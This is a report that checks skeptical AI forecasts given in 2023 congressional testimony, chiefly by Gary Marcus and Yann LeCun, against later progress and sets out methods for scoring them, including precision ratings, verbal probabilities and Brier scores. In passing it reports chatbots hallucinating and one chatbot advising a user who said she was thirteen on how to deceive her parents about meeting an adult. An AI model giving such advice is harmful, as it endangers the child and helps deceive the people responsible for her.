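# Skeptical AI forecasts in congressional testimony, checked against progress from 2023 to 2025

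## What skeptical witnesses were arguing about

Between 2023 and 2025, US congressional committees called many witnesses to explain artificial intelligence. Some, the risk proponents, warned that severe or catastrophic harm could come within years. Others said that the systems in the news made things up, could not really reason or plan, and were far from human intelligence. These are skeptical claims, meaning claims that AI is, or will for some time remain, less capable, less reliable or less dangerous than other people say. Many were forecasts, or close enough to be checked against what AI had done by the end of 2025.

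OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On May 16, 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard three witnesses: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had criticized the methods behind these systems for years. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), begins with the chair, Richard Blumenthal, playing a recording of an opening statement that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had read in an imitation of his voice. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet caught the public's attention.

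Much of the session was about whether Congress should create an agency to license AI models. Altman wanted one, but told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was for what might come on the way to human-level systems, not for what models could do at the time. He was not sure how long that would take. To decide how soon to act, legislators need an estimate of what the systems will be able to do and when. If the estimate is too slow, the law will come too late, and if it is too fast, Congress will create an agency and use up a good deal of political will to regulate systems that nobody has built.

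### The hearing record

A witness usually sends the committee a written statement, delivers a shorter version aloud, and then takes questions. Members can send more questions afterwards, which the witness answers in writing. They can also attach letters, articles and reports. The May 16 volume includes all of these. Blumenthal alone submitted ten attachments, including a report of more than 1,200 pages from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.

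It matters whether a statement comes from written or spoken testimony, because witnesses draft and qualify the written statement in advance but give spoken answers in rounds of five or seven minutes, often while a senator is interrupting. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee on September 19, 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he said that language models have limited abilities to reason. According to the committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he told the senators flatly that afternoon that current models could neither plan nor reason. Scoring only the spoken answer would mean scoring a stronger claim than the one he wrote.

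The written answers pose a different problem because they come late. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, four weeks after the hearing, Marcus (2023) predicted that AI able to reason about human values was a long way off, a forecast absent from the spoken testimony. Meta took nearly four months, until January 12, 2024, to answer the Intelligence Committee's written questions, and it answered as a company, not in LeCun's name. The plain-text edition of the May volume also ends with the spoken session, so a word search of it misses the prepared statements and the written answers.

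### The terms

Developers train large language models to predict text. LeCun told the senators that the models learn to fill in the blanks. To guess missing words well, a model has to build an internal representation of meaning, style and syntax, which developers can use for other tasks, such as translating or sorting documents by topic. A model that repeatedly predicts the next word can answer questions and write essays and code.

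That procedure does not check whether a likely-sounding sentence is true. When the model presents a false statement as fact, people call it a hallucination. Marcus told the subcommittee about a chatbot that had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Senator Amy Klobuchar said her office had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the draft sent voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. Aleksander Mądry, a machine learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had also told the House Oversight Committee that models like ChatGPT hallucinate and are not completely reliable, as Courthouse News reported in *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech*.

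A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. Witnesses who assessed language models in 2023 were assessing models without this training.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The example in May 2023 was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that could use the internet and write source code. Outside developers built it within weeks of OpenAI letting ChatGPT connect to other software. Marcus told the senators that Auto-GPT frightened him because of the cybersecurity risks it might bring, and he wanted an outside agency to be satisfied about those risks before anyone released such a product.

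A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Marcus warned the subcommittee that a model can score well from memory if the test questions, or close variants of them, were in its training data, which the companies did not disclose. That warning still applies, and anyone citing a high score as evidence against a skeptical claim has to address it.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The witnesses often used the term but rarely defined it. Marcus linked it to the replacement of a large fraction of human jobs. LeCun preferred the term "human-level intelligence" and gave the example of a child, who easily learns to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, which no domestic robot can do. A system that wrote excellent software but could not load a dishwasher would fall short of LeCun's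 example, though it might meet someone else's standard.

### Four different claims

The witnesses' doubts sort into four claims, and a person can hold any one of them without the rest.

The narrowest skeptical claim is that models will keep making things up. Altman conceded to Blumenthal that the technology still made mistakes, but said the models were getting more accurate. So the disagreement is about whether the errors will continue and how often they will occur. A model that invents one citation in ten thousand still hallucinates, but not to the degree that worried the senators.

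Other forecasts were about behavior, namely that models would stay unreliable and poor at planning. A model can make no false statements and still fail partway through a twenty-step task. LeCun argued that language models retrieve plans from their training and adapt them, which he did not count as planning. Benjamin Jensen, a military strategist on the same panel, objected that retrieval and dialogue are already a large part of good military planning. LeCun was arguing about how models produce plans and Jensen about whether models are useful for planning, so evidence for one claim does little to settle the other.

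Another claim is that language models will stop improving, or that they cannot reason at all. Later results can check the first part fairly directly, because it predicts a trend. The second is harder to check, because someone who believes it can attribute a model's success on an unfamiliar problem to memory. The claim that they cannot reason also applies to only one method. LeCun was pessimistic about language models but quite optimistic about AI. He expected a different kind of system, which plans its answers to satisfy set constraints, probably within the next decade, and he cautioned the senators against extrapolating from the limits of the models they had.

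One skeptical claim was that human-level AI and its dangers are distant. Marcus suggested AGI might take fifty years. LeCun imagined a decade or two for human-level systems and said the number might be wrong. Both estimates are for human-level AI, and the dangers could come earlier. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should bring a model under a license, Altman named persuading or manipulating people and helping to create novel biological agents. A system could conceivably do either while failing at much that people find easy. Marcus also treated the two dates separately. Asked about AI that improves itself, he said much more of it could come in two years or in twenty.

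### Doubting capability and doubting harm

Marcus's skepticism about AI was consistent with his support for a new AI agency, though the headline of Gizmodo's report, *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman*, implied that the combination was surprising. Much of the harm he described came from the models' weaknesses. A chatbot does not have to be clever to give bad medical advice to millions of people, or to play therapist to someone in danger. If models are less capable than their makers say, they pose less risk of outwitting their operators but more risk to people who trust them too much.

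Marcus had also signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not, but it did not call for a halt to AI development in general. According to The Decoder, the other signers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who testified to the same Senate subcommittee that July alongside Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (Hendrix, *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*, 2023). The letter describes AI systems as becoming "human-competitive at general tasks," but Marcus did not describe them that way to the Senate. He said he had taken the letter in spirit and not literally, had signed it to draw attention to the problems, and did not think a pause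 was realistic.

Marcus wanted outside review before a company released an AI system to something like 100 million people, and he modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration. A company would submit a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and independent experts would examine it and could demand more data. Small research releases would need little more than registration. A monitoring agency would watch products after release and could recall them. Montgomery called AI transformative and did not emphasize its limits, yet she was the only one of the three witnesses who balked at a new agency.

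LeCun shared many of Marcus's doubts about language models but drew a different policy conclusion from them. He favored open release, in which a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, so that others can run and modify it. He thought that not every model had to be open and that the law should not require it. But he argued that more people would find and fix the flaws in an open model, and that no single company should control the systems through which everyone would one day get their information. He told the senators that people had been using open language models for three years and that the harm had not materialized. He went further outside Congress, in a post aimed at Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. There he called control of AI by a few companies the most dangerous outcome, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief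 Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*.

LeCun was calm partly because he thought human-level AI was far away, but he also doubted that it would be harmful when it came. He told the Intelligence Committee to imagine assistants possibly smarter than the people they worked for, and compared them to a senator's staff. Faster progress than he expected would therefore count against his view of language models, but only evidence about what capable machines do, or what people do with them, would count against his view of the danger.

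## Collecting the statements from the record

A fair check of these claims requires the witnesses' own words and a rule for which statements count. Most of the relevant statements came up in answers about other topics, and some of the sharpest forecasts are in an essay that a witness only mentioned at the hearing.

Testimony here means what a witness said at a committee hearing, plus the written statement and written answers the witness supplied for it, whether or not the witness was under oath. Blumenthal swore in his three witnesses and explained that this was the Judiciary Committee's custom. Mark Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, turned to the panel after his opening remarks without administering an oath. Requiring an oath would include Marcus's testimony and exclude LeCun's for a reason unrelated to AI.

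The rule leaves out some statements that senators heard or read. On December 6, 2023, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng took part in the eighth Senate AI Insight Forum. His *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) refers to "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe," dismissing the danger as flatly as anything Marcus or LeCun told a committee. But Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators hosted the forum, rather than a committee, and Ng was not a witness. Counting his statement would also mean counting everything that risk proponents submitted to the forums.

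The collection also excludes senators' own remarks, even skeptical ones. For example, it omits Warner's statement at the opening of the September hearing that hallucinations raised serious questions about using even the most advanced models for critical work.

### Finding the words

The Government Publishing Office prints a volume for each hearing, but slowly, and both volumes used here for 2023 hearings came out in 2024. Unofficial transcripts appear much sooner. Hendrix (2023) posted *Transcript* on the day of the May hearing, called it a rush transcript, and told readers to check quotations against the video. Such a transcript helps in finding a passage, but it is risky to quote from.

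The contents page of an official hearing volume is the place to start, because a witness's words appear in several parts of the volume. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's volume for the May 16 hearing, Marcus's opening statement begins on page 9, his prepared statement on page 71, and his answers to three senators on pages 166, 167 and 169.

Word searches miss LeCun's prepared statement, just as they miss Marcus's. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2024) reproduces LeCun's statement as images on pages 13 to 17, so a search for "limited abilities to reason" finds nothing. The phrase is in the separate copy on the committee's website. Searches can also miss words split between lines. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who testified beside LeCun, said that the productivity effects of some technologies take decades to materialize, but a search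 for "materialize" misses the remark for this reason.

Even a careful search would miss some forecasts because witnesses made them while answering questions about other subjects, so the only safe method is to read each hearing in full. Marcus mentioned fifty years for AGI in an answer about jobs. LeCun gave his estimate of a decade or two when Ossoff asked whether the law should require open-source models, and he said that language models could not plan when Warner asked whether companies should do all their own safety testing. No senator at either hearing asked outright when human-level AI would arrive. Blumenthal came closest when he asked Marcus how soon self-aware AI would be usable.

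Official transcripts also contain slips. In the Intelligence Committee's transcript, LeCun tells Warner that one of the things he has been working on is "AI systems are capable of planning and reasoning." He evidently meant systems *that* are capable of it, since he says next that current language models cannot plan. Quoting the first sentence alone would attribute to him the opposite of his view.

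Advice about what kind of AI to build can sound like a skeptical forecast. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Senate Homeland Security Committee in November 2023 that "we need to think beyond" systems that aim at general human intelligence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*. He could have given this advice even if he expected AGI within two years.

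Sam Altman's statement to Senator Chris Coons that OpenAI's systems were "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect" is harder to classify. It could in principle be on the list, since someone who isn't a skeptic can still make a skeptical claim. But Altman was explaining why OpenAI released its models early, before they became much more powerful. He was not disputing anyone's account of what they could do, and he did not suggest that they would stay weak for long.

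### The statements

The quotations below are exact, with the subject added in brackets where it would otherwise be unclear. The last column groups them under the four claims described earlier: that models make things up, that they are unreliable or poor at planning, that they cannot reason or will stop improving, and that human-level AI and its dangers are far off.

| Witness | Date | Part of the record | Words | Kind of claim |
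|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | May 16, 2023 | Opening statement | "inherent unreliability of current systems" | Unreliable |
| Marcus | May 16, 2023 | Spoken, to Blumenthal | "We're not that close to artificial general intelligence" | Far off |
| Marcus | May 16, 2023 | Spoken, to Blumenthal | "In 20 years, people will laugh at this" (the AI of 2023) | Unreliable, poor at planning |
| Marcus | May 16, 2023 | Spoken, to Blumenthal | "maybe let's say it's 50 years" (until AGI) | Far off |
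| Marcus | May 16, 2023 | Spoken, to Kennedy | "poor at behaving in ethical fashion" (current technology) | Unreliable |
| Marcus | May 16, 2023 | Spoken, to Hirono | "We don't know how to build a system that understands harm" | Cannot reason |
| Marcus | May 16, 2023 | Spoken, to Booker | "we don't have machines that can really, for example, self-improve themselves" | Far off |
| Marcus | May 16, 2023 | Spoken, to Blumenthal | "could happen in 2 years, it could happen in 20 years" (much more self-improvement) | Far off, with no firm date |
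| Marcus | May 16, 2023 | Spoken, to Blumenthal | "They're going to hallucinate medical advice" | Makes things up |
| Marcus | May 16, 2023 | Spoken, to Blumenthal | "I don't think that's where we are right now" (long-term risk) | Far off |
| Marcus | June 13, 2023 | Written answers | "a long way away" (AI that could reason about human values) | Far off |
| Marcus | June 13, 2023 | Written answers | "not a good substrate" (generative AI, for that reasoning) | Cannot reason |
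| Marcus | June 13, 2023 | Written answers | "I don't see how current technology can fully avoid such things" (harmful advice to teenagers) | Unreliable |
| LeCun | September 19, 2023 | Written statement | "limited abilities to reason" | Cannot reason, in a weak form |
| LeCun | September 19, 2023 | Written statement | "quite far from approximating human intelligence" | Far off |
| LeCun | September 19, 2023 | Spoken, to Cornyn | "very far from having human intelligence" | Far off |
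| LeCun | September 19, 2023 | Spoken, to Cornyn | "This is why we don't have self-driving cars" | Far off |
| LeCun | September 19, 2023 | Spoken, to Cornyn | "We don't have domestic robots that can clear up the dinner table" | Far off |
| LeCun | September 19, 2023 | Spoken, to Ossoff | "let's say a decade or two from now" (human-level AI) | Far off |
| LeCun | September 19, 2023 | Spoken, to Warner | "not very good for producing things that are factually correct" | Makes things up |
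| LeCun | September 19, 2023 | Spoken, to Warner | "Current LLMs are not capable of planning" | Poor at planning |
| LeCun | September 19, 2023 | Spoken, to Warner | "They're not capable of reasoning" | Cannot reason |
| LeCun | September 19, 2023 | Spoken, to Warner | "over the next decade, probably" (AI that can plan in the real world) | Poor at planning |
| Ding | September 19, 2023 | Spoken, to King | "takes decades to materialize" (the effect on productivity) | Slow adoption, not scored |
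| Ding | September 19, 2023 | Spoken, to Rounds | "take a very long time to diffuse" (new technologies, in militaries) | Far off, for military use |

Of the 23 quotations from Marcus and LeCun, only seven look ahead. The rest describe AI as it stood in 2023.

The table covers two hearings, and witnesses who are not in it may also have said something skeptical. Readers can look for the testimony of William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's volume for September 12, 2023. The philosopher Shannon Vallor testified at the same hearing as Acemoglu. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, lists Margaret Mitchell, a former research scientist at Google, among the witnesses at the Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on September 17, 2024.

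### What the witnesses were answering

Several of these lines mean something different, usually something milder, once the rest of the answer is back in place.

Marcus's figure of fifty years is the clearest example. Blumenthal had asked about jobs, and Marcus said that this technology, unlike earlier ones, would eventually destroy more work than it created. He said this might take ten years or a hundred, and he did not think anybody knew. A few sentences later, while discussing the effect of AGI on labor, he mentioned fifty years as an aside. He was probably picking a round number from the middle of that range. It is still the only figure he gave for AGI, so it belongs in the table, but anyone quoting it should include the range of ten to a hundred years.

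Marcus's line about people laughing in twenty years is skeptical about the AI of 2023 but rather optimistic about what would follow. Future users would laugh at systems that were unreliable, could not really plan and had limited reasoning abilities, because their own would be so much better. Blumenthal had opened the hearing with much the same thought, comparing GPT-4 to the first clunky cell phones, though his timescale was only a decade. Marcus did not say how long the weaknesses would last, so his remark could still hold even if engineers had fixed all of them by 2025.

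He was not quite consistent about self-improvement. He told Senator Cory Booker that machines could not really do it, and later told Blumenthal that current systems had some modest self-improvement. He declined to guess about self-awareness. His medical prediction was firm, but he expected some of the advice to be good and some bad, and he wanted tight regulation for that reason.

In a written answer to a question about teenagers, Marcus recalled a chatbot that had advised a user claiming to be thirteen on how to deceive her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man. He saw no way to guarantee the safety of such systems except by keeping children off them. He thought AI that reasoned about human values might do better, and he wanted the government to fund research on it. Elsewhere in his written answers, he described existing systems as "regurgitating statistics with little comprehension."

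Senator John Cornyn asked LeCun why nobody had talked about AI until recently, even though it dated back to 1956. LeCun answered that researchers had repeatedly found a new idea, believed it would lead to machines as intelligent as people, and turned out to be wrong. Each idea solved some problems but did not produce human-level intelligence, and he thought the same was true of the current one. Engineers could train a machine to beat people at a narrow task, he said, but they had no way to train one as efficiently as a person or even an animal learns. He blamed that gap for the lack of self-driving cars and household robots. The past failures are a fair reason for caution about any new method, though they cannot show that the latest one will fail too.

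In his written statement, LeCun also admitted that the success of language models had surprised people in the field, himself included. This admission comes just before the sentence about limited abilities to reason. His claim that language models could not plan came in a narrower context, when he was explaining why he would not use them for defense. He granted that other kinds of AI could already plan in games such as Go, poker and Diplomacy.

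Ding's two statements are about how quickly people adopt a technology. He told Senator Angus King that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, take decades to show up in productivity figures. That statement is not scored because it is about the economy. His other statement is relevant to danger. After Senator Mike Rounds suggested that AI weapons were already on the battlefield, Ding replied that, to the best of his knowledge, no military was using the latest kind of AI at scale. From this he took the "optimistic view" that there was still time to work out some of the problems, and added that others in the room might disagree.

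### Did anyone forecast a plateau?

Nobody at either hearing told the senators that language models would stop improving.

Marcus came closest to predicting a plateau near the end of the May session, when he explained to Booker why he had signed the pause letter. He wanted more work on trustworthy AI and less on "a bigger version of something we already know to be unreliable." He had already complained to Senator John Kennedy that bigger models were the popular thing to fund, and told Blumenthal that some basic paradigms had not yet been invented. Together, these remarks amount to a claim that larger language models will not be enough. That claim is weaker than predicting a plateau, because a model could improve on every test each year and still be too unreliable to trust with a patient.

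Right after calling language models too unreliable for military planning, LeCun told Warner that "this technology is going to make progress." He then described a different kind of system, so it is hard to tell whether he meant language models or AI in general, but he did not predict a standstill in either case.

Senator Warner made the remark most like a plateau claim. He told Jensen that from November to about May people had expected scale to decide who succeeded with large language models, "and then it switched." He asked what would matter instead. Jensen said that people would, and that scale would still help in spotting data that an adversary had tampered with. But Warner was asking about competition. He had mentioned earlier that Meta's release of its Llama models might let newcomers build something similar at a small fraction of the cost. Cheap imitation is bad for the leading company's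 profits, but it is little evidence about whether the best models will keep improving.

### The linked essay

For a forecast about the limits of scale one has to follow a link. Marcus told Booker that the appendix to his statement included an essay he had written before GPT-4 came out. Marcus (2022), in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, guaranteed that the new model would blow people's minds and then made what he called seven dark predictions:

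1. GPT-4 would still be reckless and hard to control, and would make stupid errors that users could not easily foresee.
2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would still be unreliable. It would solve many questions from older benchmarks but trip up in longer and more complex scenarios, and its medical advice would not be trustworthy.
3. Fluent hallucinations would still be common and easy to induce, which would make the model more useful for misinformation. Its safeguards would be too weak at some times and too strict at others, and bad actors would eventually copy much of it without them.
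4. Developers would not be able to connect its output reliably to other software, such as a database or a virtual assistant.
5. It would not by itself be AGI. Without outside help it would not beat Cicero, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, or reliably drive a car, or guide a versatile household robot.
6. Alignment, the match between what people want and what machines do, would remain a critical unsolved problem, and people would find hidden bias in the model within days or months.
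7. Large language models might turn out to be part of the route to AGI, but only part. Scaling alone would be useful "only to a point," and within a decade, maybe much less, the field would turn to combining language models with other techniques.

Marcus made most of these predictions on the condition that GPT-4 had essentially the same architecture as GPT-3, as was rumored.

The seventh prediction is the closest Marcus came to forecasting a plateau before Congress, but he did not say that progress would stop. He thought scaling would reach its limit before it produced trustworthy general intelligence, but he did not say at what point this would happen or how to measure it. His only deadline, a decade, was for a change in what researchers work on.

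It is reasonable to count the essay as testimony, because Marcus supplied the link himself, described the essay to the senators and took credit for it. The essay also shows what he thought in more detail than an answer given during a senator's seven minutes of questioning.

The case against including linked material is stronger. A senator can press a witness on what he says, but hardly on a web page that nobody has read aloud at the hearing. There is also no natural limit to the material that links could bring in. The written answers that Marcus sent in June link to newspaper articles, his own newsletter and a post by the technology critic Tristan Harris, so a rule that included everything linked would attribute Harris's words to Marcus. Worse, it would let the scorer search years of a witness's writing for the forecast that turned out best or worst.

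OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months before the hearing. When Marcus told Booker that he had expected the model to hallucinate, help spread misinformation and have trouble with physical and psychological reasoning, he was reporting a past forecast and implying that it had come true. He also reused the image from his first prediction in his opening statement, comparing the machines people had already built to bulls in a china shop. By May 16 the first six predictions were about a product that anyone could try. Only the seventh, which he did not read out, was still about the future.

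The parts of the essay that Marcus repeated aloud count as testimony, dated to the day he said them. The rest counts as published opinion that he directed the senators to. It can help explain what he meant, and the seventh prediction is worth checking for its own sake, but neither affects the score for what he told Congress.

The essay is easy to confuse with a later version. Marcus reissued it almost word for word as *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, replacing "GPT-4" with "GPT-5." The two versions make the same predictions about different models, so they have to be checked at different times. Marcus (2025) judged that the original seven predictions largely held for every model released in 2024, except for the seventh, which he listed as still pending.

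## Turning a statement into a claim that can be checked

None of the quotations from Marcus or LeCun includes a numerical probability, and only five mention a number of years. Anyone who went straight to asking whether each one came true would have to decide what it meant while already knowing the outcome. The scorer therefore has to do most of the interpretation before looking at what AI did.

Political analysts write forecasts in much the same way. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) presents a way to score 237 such forecasts from fourteen published documents, including two US National Intelligence Estimates. Readers estimated from the wording alone how probable the writer thought each event was. Other people, who had not seen the documents, judged whether the event had happened. Scoring testimony requires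 the same two steps, after some sorting of the statements.

### Sorting the statements

A statement to Congress about AI is usually a description of the present, a forecast, a conditional or a recommendation. Altman described the present when he told the subcommittee that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer. Marcus made a forecast when he told Hawley that hypertargeted advertising was "definitely going to come." Altman stated his worst fear as a conditional: "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

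Recommendations can look like forecasts when they contain a date. In his written answers, Marcus proposed that after perhaps three years, systems that could not identify and pay their sources should lose legal access to copyrighted work. He did not predict whether anyone would meet that deadline.

Only unconditional forecasts go on to the next step. Recommendations are left out, and so are conditional forecasts, because a forecast whose condition never holds is neither right nor wrong. Lehner and colleagues also left out conditionals. Sentences that combine a forecast with a recommendation need to be split first. For example, Marcus wrote that AI able to reason about human values was a long way off and that the government should fund it, and only the first half is a forecast.

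A description of AI can be checked as a forecast only if it implies that the situation will last. Marcus spoke of the "inherent unreliability" of current systems, which implies that the next release would not fix it. He also told Hirono that nobody knew how to build a system that understood harm and that doing so might take new technology, which implies that the weakness will last as long as developers keep using existing methods. But when he said of long-term risk, "I don't think that's where we are right now," he made no claim about the period after May 2023.

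A hostile scorer could abuse this part of the rule by turning almost any complaint about 2023 models into a forecast and then marking it wrong. When a statement could be read either way, it is fairer to treat it as a description and check it only against the AI that existed at the time.

### Fixing the terms

For each remaining statement, the scorer writes down the event, the threshold at which it counts as having happened, the date, and the source that will settle the question.

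When a statement is left vague, readers can disagree about how likely it makes an event sound and even about whether the event happened. In one of the intelligence estimates, analysts wrote that Turkey was determined to eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the implied chance that Turkey would do it at 30, 50 and 70 percent. Two people checked the outcome, and one decided that it had happened while the other decided that it had not. Across all the documents, such pairs agreed 79 percent of the time. Lehner and colleagues kept the vague wording on purpose because they wanted to judge whole documents, but they advised researchers who compare several forecasters to use well-defined events. That advice applies to comparing skeptical witnesses with risk proponents.

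Marcus predicted that chatbots would hallucinate medical advice. The event is clear enough, but the threshold could be a single false answer or one answer in a hundred, and the verdict may depend on which the scorer picks. The source matters as much, because a scorer who waits until dozens of tests are available can easily find one that supports either side. A published test by people who do not work for the model's developer is a reasonable choice if the scorer settles on the kind of test beforehand.

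Ideally somebody would have done all this in 2023. A person who does it later may unintentionally choose the threshold that gives the expected verdict. Lehner and colleagues looked for a similar bias in their readers, who estimated probabilities for eleven documents years after the forecasts and for the other three near the start of the forecast period. Hindsight should have made the late estimates look more accurate, but they were no better than the early ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because the two groups of documents covered different years and the later forecasts may have been easier. Hindsight may also affect the scoring of AI forecasts more, since a scorer has probably used a chatbot recently, while a reader in the study may have forgotten what happened in Sudan in 2007. It helps if one person writes the claims and somebody else, who has not seen the testimony, looks up the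 outcomes.

Most of the statements have no deadline, so the scorer has to choose when to judge them. The first date is the end of 2025, when the period of testimony ends. That leaves more than two years for the 2023 statements to come true. The second date is December 2026, because AI has changed so fast that a verdict from a year earlier may mislead a reader today.

A later scoring date tends to hurt skeptical claims and help forecasts of rapid progress, because "AI cannot do this" may turn from true to false over time but rarely turns back. To avoid choosing whichever date suits one side, the scorer bases the score on the end of 2025 and uses December 2026 only to note whether the verdict has changed. If a witness named a later date, as LeCun did when he said a decade or two, the claim stays open at both dates unless the event has already happened. While a claim is open, the scorer can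 record only how likely the witness made an early arrival sound.

### Scoring precision

A forecast can be right because it was vague. In an example from *Probabilities Associated with Precise and Vague Forecasts*, a forecast that temperatures will rise by 2 to 6 degrees is more likely to be right than a forecast of 3 to 4 degrees, yet people often trust the narrower one more. A witness who makes a precise forecast takes a larger risk of being wrong and deserves some credit for that, separate from the credit for being right.

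The precision score runs from 0 to 5, with one point for each of these:

- **Event:** a reader can tell what would have to happen.
- **Threshold:** the witness indicates how much of it, or how often, would count.
- **Date:** the witness gives a time that rules out some other times.
- **Probability:** the witness gives a number or a range of numbers. A word such as "likely" does not earn the point.
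- **Conditions:** the witness explains what the forecast depends on, or what would exempt it.

Here are the scores for five of Marcus's statements.

| Statement | Event | Threshold | Date | Probability | Conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We're not that close to artificial general intelligence" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "maybe let's say it's 50 years" (until AGI) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
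| "could happen in 2 years, it could happen in 20 years" (much more self-improvement) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "They're going to hallucinate medical advice" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "I don't see how current technology can fully avoid such things" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Some of these points are debatable. AGI gets the event point only because Marcus said it would replace a large fraction of human jobs, which a reader can look for. The remark about two or twenty years contains two numbers but gets no point for a date, because it rules nothing out.

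The last statement gets the highest precision score even though it is the least informative of the five. "Fully avoid" sets a perfectly clear threshold of no failures at all, which makes it very easy for a pessimist to be right. Precision does not measure how informative a forecast is, so it cannot replace a score for accuracy. The totals for skeptical witnesses and risk proponents can't be calculated until each claim has a verdict.

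### Words for probability

Scoring a forecast's accuracy requires a probability, but witnesses mostly described likelihood in words. US intelligence agencies define "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for anything above 66 percent.

Ordinary readers follow neither very closely. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what numbers the writers had in mind. The average best estimate for "likely" was 73 percent, compared with 54 percent in an earlier study that used sentences about climate. Participants also gave a lowest and a highest figure for each word. When they saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32 percent on average. Printing the official numbers in brackets after the word raised this to 66 percent. A link to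 a table of definitions barely helped, and fewer than half of the people given the link clicked on it.

Averages also hide the differences between individuals. Lehner and colleagues cite research in which people's readings of "likely" ran from 30 to 80 percent.

People seem to disagree more about what a probability phrase means when it is worded negatively. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of the best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely." Skeptical claims are mostly negative ("not that close," "a long way away"), so they probably need wider ranges than a risk proponent's "likely," though the experiment did not test those phrases.

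Some expressions of likelihood are safer to convert into percentages than others. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, an article the CIA later declassified, found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. LeCun's "over the next decade, probably," about AI that can plan, is therefore one of the easier cases, and 55 to 80 percent is a reasonable range for it.

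A statement with no hedge should count as less than 100 percent. When the intelligence analysts wrote that Syria "continues to provide safe haven" for Iraqi exiles, readers took this to mean, on average, an 85 percent chance that it would continue. For a similar statement about violence in Kirkuk, the average was 88 percent. A range of 85 to 99 percent therefore seems fair for "They're going to hallucinate medical advice."

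Statements with "could" or "may" get no probability in this report. Marcus's remark that much more self-improvement could happen in two years is compatible with a chance of 5 percent or 60 percent. Such statements can at most be judged true or false, if they can be judged at all. Meteorologists have the same difficulty with outlooks written in words. For these, guidance from the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists only visual checks and comparisons by category, not probability scores.

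### The Brier score and the skill score

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts when Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, proposed what is now called the Brier score. According to his 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, one of the main difficulties was agreeing on a scale for how good a forecast is.

For an event that either happens or does not, the Brier score is

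(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A witness who gives 80 percent to something that happens scores 0.04, and 0.64 if it does not happen. Somebody who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. The score for a set of forecasts is the average.

Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. Suppose that a witness believes the chance is q but states p. The score the witness should expect is

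q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what the witness states, and the term before it is smallest when p equals q.

A low score is not impressive if the question was easy. The skill score compares the witness with a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (witness's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who only matches the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. For claims about AI, a natural baseline is "no change," meaning a 90 percent chance that AI still cannot do on the resolution date what it could not do on the day of the testimony. The 90 percent is a judgment, and the scorer has to choose it in advance, like everything else.

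Both scores can mislead when witnesses choose their own topics. The writers studied by Lehner and colleagues tended to skip obvious forecasts and discuss hard ones. Their average error looks poor, at 0.36 on a scale where always saying 50 percent gives 0.5, but their calibration was good. When forecasts with similar probabilities were grouped together, the share of events that happened differed from the stated probability by only 11 percentage points on average. A skeptical witness may have an advantage, since it is usually easy to predict correctly that something dramatic will not happen within two years. The fairest comparison is between witnesses who addressed the same event.

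### Converting "50 years"

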